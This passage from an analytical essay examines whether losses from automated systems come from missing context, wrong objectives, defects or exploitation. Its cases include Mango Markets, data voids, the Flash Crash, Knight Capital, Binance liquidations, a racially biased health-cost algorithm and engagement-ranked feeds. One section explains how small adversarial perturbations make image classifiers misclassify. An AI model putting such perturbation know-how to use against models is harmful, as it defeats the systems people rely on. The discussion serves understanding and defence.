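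In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities counts because prosecutors had not shown that New York was the right place to try them. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that this left prosecutors to decide whether to try those counts again. Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence of a false statement to Mango. The platform had no terms of service, and he found nothing to show that its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay. Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, since the platform measured that itself.

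DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out the arguments prosecutors filed in December 2025. They say the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts in good health until they repaid. They also argue that the software doesn't make the case unusual, since banks use programs to approve loans too, and the people who controlled Mango's program could pause it, as they did after the withdrawal.

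A similar case ended in November 2026. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. The bots searched for pending transactions and tried to profit by trading just ahead of them. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the brothers offered a bait transaction that led the bots to buy tokens that were hard to resell. They then got an early look at the pending trades and replaced their promised purchase with a sale. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen next, which is almost the definition of context ignorance. But a software defect also contributed, because the early look depended on a bug in another program, which its makers patched within 24 hours.

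The brothers' first trial had ended with a deadlocked jury. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke then acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment without terms of use and compared the case with Eisenberg's. She did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken other laws. Toon's report still described the charges against Eisenberg as overturned.

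These rulings depend on what the defendants represented to the software, so they do not establish what caused the losses. This focus on representations is awkward for systems with narrow world models, because they require few statements that could be false. A dishonest borrower has several chances to lie to a bank that asks about other accounts and repayment plans, but a program that reads only a price can lose money to someone who made no false statement.

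### Fraud, bad design or a single price

Prosecutors describe the Mango case as old-fashioned fraud, which makes Eisenberg the cause. He called it a legal trading strategy that exploited a flaw in the platform's design. The case can also be described as context ignorance, because the platform used one price for MNGO and did not measure how much of the gain anyone could collect.

The repair test supports both the prosecutors' description and the last one. There would have been no loss that day without Eisenberg, but a platform meant to lend only against collectable assets would also have refused him if it had had the right information. Part of that information was already in its records. The selling account had only about $5 million to cover its losses, and a rise of just over one cent in the price of MNGO would use that up. The program apparently stored this fact but did not use it to limit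 what the other account could borrow, so it did not know the fact in the narrow sense of "know".

Eisenberg's description also has some merit. The designers could have allowed for thin markets without any new source of data, just as the designers at Thule could have allowed for the rising moon. A cap on position size would also have prevented most of the loss, but it would have limited what the program could do without correcting its model of the market. Redrafting the rules would not have enabled the program to detect that one person held both accounts, though, because its data can be exactly the same when two strangers trade with each other as when one person trades with himself.

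A design flaw does not excuse the person who uses it, and the law seems to allow this view. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not accept Mango's own functions as a defence for the trading on other exchanges, and judged that trading by its effect on the wider market.

For anyone deciding what to repair, though, ignorance is a more useful diagnosis than exploitation. Convicting one trader leaves the platform open to the next, but if the platform had information about which gains it could collect, no trader could exploit it by this method.

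### Data voids

Search engines have a comparable weakness. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for queries that return few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) extends the term to searches for which relevant material exists but is deeply problematic.

A search engine can rank only the pages it has. A misleading page has to compete with thousands of others for a common query, but the same ranking rule may put it at the top for a query that almost nobody else has written about. Nieman Lab (2019) gives the example of "sandy hook crisis actors", a phrase from the conspiracy theory that a school shooting in Connecticut was staged. People with reliable information about the shooting had little reason to use those words, so a search for them would mostly have found pages by people who believed the theory.

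Most voids do no harm while nobody searches for the term. According to the summary of *Data voids*, this can change when news breaks or a reporter uses an unfamiliar phrase, and manipulators sometimes work quickly to fill the gap. The lending program has the same problem. A random query will rarely fall into a void, but a manipulator can choose a phrase, write the pages and then encourage people to search for it.

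Golebiewski and boyd call data voids "a security vulnerability", which places them under exploitation. The repair test is less clear. Removing the manipulators would leave an empty page of results, which is usually harmless. Adding reliable pages would also help, even if the manipulators remained active. But the page that the search engine needed may not exist, so the missing knowledge is not quite a fact that it failed to obtain. The search engine could have detected that its evidence was thin. It could then show a warning or fewer results, although many innocent queries about obscure subjects would trigger the same response.

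### When the information is already in the input

The best argument that exploitation is a separate cause comes from attacks on systems that, unlike Mango's programs and the search engine, lack no relevant knowledge. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a trained network misclassify them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 58 per cent confidence. The changes were too small for a person to notice, but the network then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

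The altered picture still visibly shows a panda. The simulated car could not see the ambulance, but here the pixels contain everything needed for the right answer. Telling the network the photograph's location or date would not supply anything missing. The argument is that the failure was not context ignorance, because the network needed no additional fact, and that the attacker must be the cause, because the original picture caused no error.

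Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation also shows why such errors seldom happen by accident. A network adds up small amounts of evidence from many pixels. Suppose changes to 10,000 pixels each shift its score by 0.01. An attacker who makes them all push the same way shifts the score by 100, but if the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total shift is typically about 1. Random noise of the same strength may therefore leave the answer unchanged.

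Someone who thinks that all exploitation depends on ignorance can make two replies. The first is that context would often help. A car whose map records a stop sign at a junction could stop there even if someone had altered the sign to confuse its camera. But this does not show that the camera system failed because it lacked the map. Extra information can compensate for a fault without fixing it, as eligibility data did for the benefits program with the wrong objective.

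The other reply is that the network was more deeply ignorant, because it had learned the wrong idea of what makes a panda. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, offers some support. They altered pictures so that a network mistook them for something else, and gave each picture the mistaken label. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered ones far better than chance. The patterns that fool networks must therefore carry real information about what ordinary pictures show, even though people do not notice them.

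This is the better reply, but it does not concern ignorance of context. The network's training did not teach it which of many useful patterns people rely on. Like the agent that collected keys, it could observe its whole situation but had not learned part of its task.

So exploitation is not just a form of context ignorance. But the attacker is not a complete explanation either, because the panda picture worked only on a network that relied on fragile patterns. Engineers can reduce this weakness without identifying an attacker by including altered pictures in the training, though this usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary ones.

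## Trading: the 2010 Flash Crash and other disputed losses

The cause of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is much less clear than the cause of the losses at Mango Markets, where everyone knew who had taken the money and how. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them over the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. Investigators have since blamed a selling program, fast traders, a trader in London, weak links between markets and late price reports.

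### Selling 9 per cent of the volume

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash. In the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), staff from both agencies traced it to unsettled markets and one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed, which the report did not name, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares.

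A program sold the contracts, aiming for 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Volume served as a proxy for liquidity, the ease of selling without moving the price. When trading is heavy, there are usually many willing buyers, and a seller who takes a small, fixed share of the trade should not overwhelm them.

This proxy fails when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves. Many of the program's first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which hold contracts only briefly. Once they held as many as they wanted, they sold some, often to each other. Every resale added to volume without bringing in a new investor, so the program sold more in the next minute. The two staffs reported that, in 14 seconds shortly before the low, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only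 about 200 to their combined holdings.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that other business amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

*S*′ = 0.09 × (*B* + *mS*)

When *m* is below about 11, sales settle at 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*m*). The results below are for *B* = 20,000.

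| Times each contract changes hands | Program's eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | No limit; they grow by more than 8 per cent a minute |

Every row assumes the same amount of other trading. Above 11, the program's own sales make it sell faster and faster, much as the two booksellers' programs drove up each other's prices. The real program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before the market reached its low. That rate does not suggest a runaway, but resales would still have made the program sell faster.

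By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and E-Mini prices began to recover. Individual shares were disrupted for longer. Accenture's shares, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent at 2:49.

As with the booksellers' multipliers, the result of the repair test depends on whether the 9 per cent was a goal or a method. It was probably a method, since the company presumably wanted a good price. A program with that aim would have slowed down if it had taken account of how few buyers were left. This information was public. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange broadcast the waiting orders at ten price levels on each side of the market.

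Some evidence suggests that slower selling was practical. The two staffs noted that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both human traders and programs that considered price and time. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the market was already under stress that day.

The company was also one of the victims. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the finance professor Bart Zhou Yueshen estimates that trading in this way cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of the value of the sale. If the program had harmed only other people, it might still have been serving its owner's objective. The harm to the company, which presumably wanted to avoid such a loss, strengthens the case that ignorance explains that loss.

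### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, replied the day after the findings were published. It defended the sale as a legitimate hedge that made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while it lasted, and less than 5 per cent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It added that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising.

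The percentages are weak evidence because, like the program, they use trading volume as a proxy. Suppose an investor sells 100 contracts and fast traders then resell them 19 times. The investor accounts for only 5 per cent of the volume but for all the selling that somebody eventually has to absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes leading up to the crash, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. The two periods may not match exactly, but the program could well have supplied most of the net selling.

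The program's lag may also explain part of the low share. It aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so if volume nearly doubled within a minute, its sales would be only about 5 per cent of the new total.

CME Group's point about timing is stronger. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the time prices reached their low and finished in about 20 minutes, it sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes, at about twice its earlier average pace, while prices rose. The selling rule was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself. It was dangerous only when buyers were scarce, and the program had no way to detect that.

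Kirilenko and colleagues mention a different objection from Nanex, a company that sells market data. Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately at the buyers' prices, and only waited for buyers to accept its own. Yueshen and his co-author Albert Menkveld, who had the seller's trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Their evidence is more direct, so Nanex's objection is probably wrong.

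### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders. They compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed for the slower intermediaries, which they called Market Makers.

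The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. They could not have absorbed an imbalance of 30,000. As prices fell further shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

These programs apparently did what their owners wanted, so neither a defect nor a wrong objective is an obvious diagnosis. They did lack information, because other traders did not know how large the company's sale was. With that information, some programs might have bought, since the selling came from one hedge and not from bad news, while others might have sold at once, ahead of an expected 40,000 more contracts. The repair test gives no answer here because nobody knows how the programs would have used the information.

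The findings support the account by the regulators' staffs, but they are not independent evidence for it, because the staffs based part of their description of the E-Mini market on an early version of the same research.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from London, of helping to cause it by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. His program typically placed sell orders for 600 contracts at each of four prices slightly above the market, 2,400 in all. Other traders would see more selling interest than there really was.

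The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that Sarao pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. Neither offence requires proof that he caused the crash. He had originally faced 22 counts. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in identifying other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

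When the charges became public, CME Group (2015) repeated its earlier conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash and offered to look at any new information.

The repair test here is whether prices would have crashed without Sarao. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* calls the question of his responsibility pointless, because answering it would mean replaying the day without his orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) looked for a substitute for that replay in *The Flash Crash*. They measured to what extent an excess of sell orders predicted the price change over the following five seconds, using 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011.

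An extra 2,400 contracts at the prices Sarao favoured lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The market fell by about 500 basis points. Even if the effect had recurred in every five-second interval of the steepest three and a half minutes, it would have totalled less than 0.6 basis points. The result was also statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash, so it could reflect a program that was active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

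Aldrich and colleagues found several days in late April and early May 2010 that had a similar excess of sell orders but no crash. Sarao admitted that he spoofed the market from January 2009 to April 2014. So his orders were clearly not enough to cause a crash under ordinary conditions.

It is harder to show that Sarao's orders were not necessary for the crash on 6 May. Their average effect over 34 days is a poor guide to their effect in a market that has almost run out of buyers, where slight selling pressure may matter far more than usual. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule out that other programs were watching for distant sell orders and left the market because of them. They also point out that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. The repair test alone therefore could not show that he was to blame.

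### Disconnected markets and late prices

Traders can buy the S&P 500 in several places, for example through E-Minis in Chicago or through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices close by buying where the index is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, explains that a large seller depends on arbitrageurs to reach buyers in other markets. They buy in the seller's market and resell elsewhere, so if they stop, the seller has only the local buyers.

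Menkveld and Yueshen found that just before the steepest part of the fall, the index's prices in different markets diverged unusually far, as did those of the 31 shares that crashed hardest. Shares whose prices diverged earlier crashed earlier. Madhavan's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) also found that measures of how widely trading was spread across venues help explain the most extreme price movements.

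According to Aldrich and colleagues, the abrupt fall began at about 2:42 p.m. Menkveld and Yueshen put the end of normal arbitrage at about 2:44:27, one minute before the low, so the breakdown could have deepened the crash but not started it. They call their evidence "suggestive" in the abstract of *The Flash Crash*, and Yueshen still lists the large sale, a technical fault and a fraudulent trader as possible causes.

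Something must also have made the arbitrageurs stop. A broken connection seems unlikely, because Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange were still reacting to E-Mini prices within 7 or 8 milliseconds until the pause. They suspect that, at least after the pause, many arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they could hold. If so, more information would not have helped them, because they could already see the price difference but could not trade on it.

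Late price reports are the purest candidate for context ignorance. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, from about the time the crash began, some SPY trades were reaching the public record later and later. Anyone relying on these reports was seeing old prices without any sign that they were old. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately after the labels appeared.

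The harm stopped after the missing fact arrived, which resembles an accidental repair test, but the exchange had paused E-Mini trading shortly before, and either change might have brought buyers back. The delays could also have been an effect of the crash, if the rush of trading made some firms fall behind with their reports. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary. Settling the matter would require knowing which price feeds the trading programs used and what made the programs withdraw, but the companies that own them keep this information private.

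The evidence therefore supports context ignorance in the selling program as a contributing cause of the Flash Crash, and most firmly as a cause of the company's own loss. It gives little support to Sarao as the main cause, and nobody has shown that a software defect was involved. This evidence is not enough to separate the effects of the program, the shortage of buyers, the breakdown of arbitrage and the late reports, because all four were present in the same few minutes. Several may have been necessary, in which case removing any one of those would have prevented the crash.

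### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the cause is much easier to establish. The SEC set out the facts in an October 2013 order, under which Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and no colleague checked the work. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag switched on Power Peg on that server.

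Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades to another part of the router and had not retested the old code, so the server kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. The router made about four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up holding some $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

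In one sense Power Peg lacked a crucial fact, that it had already finished, but that information existed inside the router. A correct installation would have prevented the loss without giving any program a new fact about the world. The ignorance resulted from a defect, as it did with the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County.

The defect does not explain why the trading continued for 45 minutes. Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could stop the router. No automatic check compared the firm's total exposure with its capital.

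The staff also misdiagnosed the problem while it was happening. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The evidence clearly supports a software defect as the initial cause of the loss. Its size depended more on the router's action authority and on what the staff did not know. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If that rate was steady, a capital check that stopped the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million. If staff had acted on the emails before the market opened, they could have prevented the loss altogether. Because either step would have helped, the record does not establish a single way to divide the avoidable loss between the unread emails and the missing check.

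### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Many traders had borrowed to enlarge their positions. When such a trader's collateral becomes too small, the exchange's software automatically closes the positions, which is called liquidation. These forced trades can push prices down further and lead to more liquidations. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

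The dispute over cause concerns Binance, the largest exchange, which accepted as collateral three tokens meant to track the value of something else. USDe is supposed to be worth a dollar, while wBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana. Binance valued the tokens at the prices in its own order book, where USDe fell to about 65 cents even though it stayed close to a dollar in other large markets. The price of wBETH fell to about $430 while ether cost well over $3,000. Binance's software then liquidated accounts that would have had enough collateral at the prices elsewhere.

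For those accounts, the repair test suggests that context ignorance was the cause. The software could have followed the same liquidation rule without closing them if it had valued each token at outside prices or at the amount holders could redeem it for. Binance already had some of this information. On 6 October, it had announced that it would switch to valuing wBETH and BNSOL at their conversion rates by 14 October.

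That announcement encouraged claims of an attack. Some traders argued that somebody had used the remaining days to sell the tokens heavily on Binance and set off liquidations. One widely shared analysis put the sales of USDe at $60 million to $90 million. Such an attack would have reversed the trick used against Mango Markets, creating a false low price instead of a false high one. The theory is plausible, but falling prices and a publicly known weakness do not prove it. Frightened holders selling into an empty order book would have produced the same prices.

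Binance blamed the wider market. On 12 October it said that prices across the market had reached their lows at about 21:20 UTC, while the three tokens lost their links to their underlying values only after 21:36. It paid about $283 million in compensation and added redemption values to its price calculations. In a fuller explanation in January 2026, it attributed the crash to the tariff news, heavy borrowing and the withdrawal of market makers, and said that congestion on the Ethereum network had slowed arbitrage between exchanges. By its figures, about three-quarters of the day's liquidations happened before the tokens' prices went wrong. It acknowledged that transfers between accounts on its platform had slowed for about half an hour.

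The same month, Star Xu, the founder of the rival exchange OKX, instead blamed Binance's promotion of USDe, which offered high interest and encouraged customers to treat the token like ordinary dollars. Some used it as collateral to borrow money and buy more USDe. This could have made the losses larger, but bitcoin reached its low before USDe fell on Binance, which is evidence against it as the cause of the general crash.

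Both companies had an interest in the answer, but the timing of the lows in public price data makes it unlikely that mispriced collateral caused most of the $19 billion in liquidations. The evidence supports missing information as the cause of a smaller group of losses, those of customers whose collateral Binance undervalued after 21:36. Determining whether an attacker or a panic pushed the tokens down would require the account records behind the sales, which Binance holds.

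## Ranking: patients and social media feeds

Although better prices would have spared some of Binance's customers, better information would not have helped a program that American health systems used to rank patients, because the program was predicting the wrong thing.

### Ranking patients by cost

Many health systems offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who needs it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, scores and objective, and to records of the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

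The program used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the people selected. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

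The program forecast cost well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But cost measures the care people receive, and Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and race and income are correlated. Discrimination and distrust of doctors probably contribute too. In an experiment that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

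Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore tend to rank Black patients below equally sick White patients, so the objective is wrong by Amodei and colleagues' definition. Giving the program each patient's race would probably have changed little, because Black and White patients with the same score already had similar costs.

### A new target with the same data

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only what each had to predict. The results below are for the patients each program placed in its top 3 per cent.

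| Target | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top-ranked group. The program became better at finding sick patients, although it was less accurate at predicting whose care would be expensive.

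The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same patients, predictors and training method but had the model predict an index combining health and cost instead of future cost alone. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

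This repair test is unusually clean because the new program had no facts that the old one lacked when it scored a patient. Training it did require a new set of outcomes, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe the repair as a change to the data, specifically to the labels. But labels set the target that a learning program is trained to predict. Accordingly, in the summary of a talk, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, Obermeyer traces the problem to the program's objective function.

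Doctors seem to have done little to correct the ranking with what they knew about their patients, unlike the call screeners in Allegheny County, who corrected faulty risk scores. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so these figures do not show exactly how well the doctors judged.

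### What the designers knew

The designers' reasons for choosing cost are less clear. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that people at several levels lacked knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would distort a target based on cost, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. *Digital health promotion* instead calls the disadvantages Black patients face "widely known" and points out that financial data are easier to obtain.

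The evidence better supports the view that the designers chose a convenient proxy. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs. Cost was also the industry's usual target, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading products by how well they predicted it. Predicting cost made some sense, since the extra care is partly meant to save money.

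Still, nothing published establishes what these designers knew. The study did not name the manufacturer, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The manufacturer was willing to check the finding and work on a new target, which is weak evidence that it had not already measured the effect. It may have known that access to care was unequal without working out how this affected its scores.

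If the designers were ignorant, that would explain how the program got the wrong objective. It would not make the failure a case of context ignorance, just as an error is still a bug when it results from a programmer misunderstanding a requirement.

### Longer sessions and happier users

Social media companies also rank by a proxy, using engagement such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent to stand for what users value. A feed has plenty of posts to choose from, unlike a search engine facing a data void, but the company has little direct evidence of which ones people were glad to see.

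Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company trying only to make its users happy could make the same mistakes in its feed as one seeking attention for advertising money. The company's objective is therefore not the only possible explanation for bad feeds. In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, much as people keep eating potato chips. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site and when to leave, but it can leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

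Let *q* be the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and let *p* be the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. An item is worth *v* on average until the reflective self has had enough, and nothing after that. The time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. On average, the user views 1/(1 − *q*) items that they want and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) because they cannot stop. The average length of a session, *T*, and its average net benefit to the user, *S*, are therefore

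*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away.

The company observes *T* but not *S*. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1, and the company makes a change that doubles the average session from 5 items to 10. Two quite different changes could do this.

| Content | Average session (*T*) | Benefit to the user (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
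| Before the change (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 items | 10 |
| More that users want to see (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 items | 20 |
| Harder to stop viewing (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 5/6) | 10 items | 5 |

A well-meaning company that thought the two explanations equally likely would keep the change, because the average benefit of 12.5 is better than 10. If it could find out which explanation was true, it would keep the change if it helped users and reverse it if it hurt them, for an average benefit of 15. Knowing the explanation would therefore add 2.5 per session, even though the company's objective is already correct. If the company kept making its content harder to stop viewing, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, at which point users would get no net benefit. Any further increase would make them quit.

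Kleinberg and colleagues point out that not observing *S* would also be a problem for a browser plug-in that re-ranked posts for the user's benefit. If the plug-in could learn only from behaviour, it too would have to favour engaging posts.

When a company aims for engagement and also lacks data on users' welfare, its objective and its information are both faulty, and the improvement depends on fixing both, as with the last 500 points in the benefits example. Survey results would make no difference to a program that maximised time spent whatever users said, and even with a better goal, little would change if time spent were still the only evidence of whether the program was meeting it.

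Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that ranking by engagement serves users nearly as well as ranking by benefit when no content is very hard to stop viewing and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest that companies test for these conditions by surveying users and checking whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer.

### Asking Twitter users

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

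The chronological set is needed for comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them. An earlier version of the article reports that 62 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked set expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological set. For hostility towards political opponents, the figures were 46 per cent in the ranked set and 38 per cent in the chronological set. Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

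Overall, participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. This fits the model's prediction that engagement is a fair guide to some content and a poor guide to the rest.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each participant said they most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's feed. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common, so ranking by stated preferences might reinforce people's existing views. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

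No one used these simulated feeds, and each drew on only about 20 tweets. With a larger pool, the ranking might have found civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. The ranking also faces practical obstacles, because users answer surveys far less often than they click, and a company that sells advertising may not want a feed that people spend less time on.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests one way that engagement can mislead. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 Americans on X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024 and used a language model to label the values that each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match the users' stated values (average correlation 0.30). But among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote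 values that conflicted with the users' own (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much greater for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

Likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched people's values. This was much less true of replies, and Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If the ranking program treats an angry reply the same as a friendly one, it lacks information that would often change the right ranking, though the reply's wording usually reveals it. This explanation is tentative because the study was an audit, not an experiment, and its data on individual engagement came from only 961 actions by 149 people.

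### Moving hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues went further and changed people's own feeds. *Science* published a later version in November 2025. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans before the posts appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four.

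After three days without changes, the researchers ran two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added more flagged posts.

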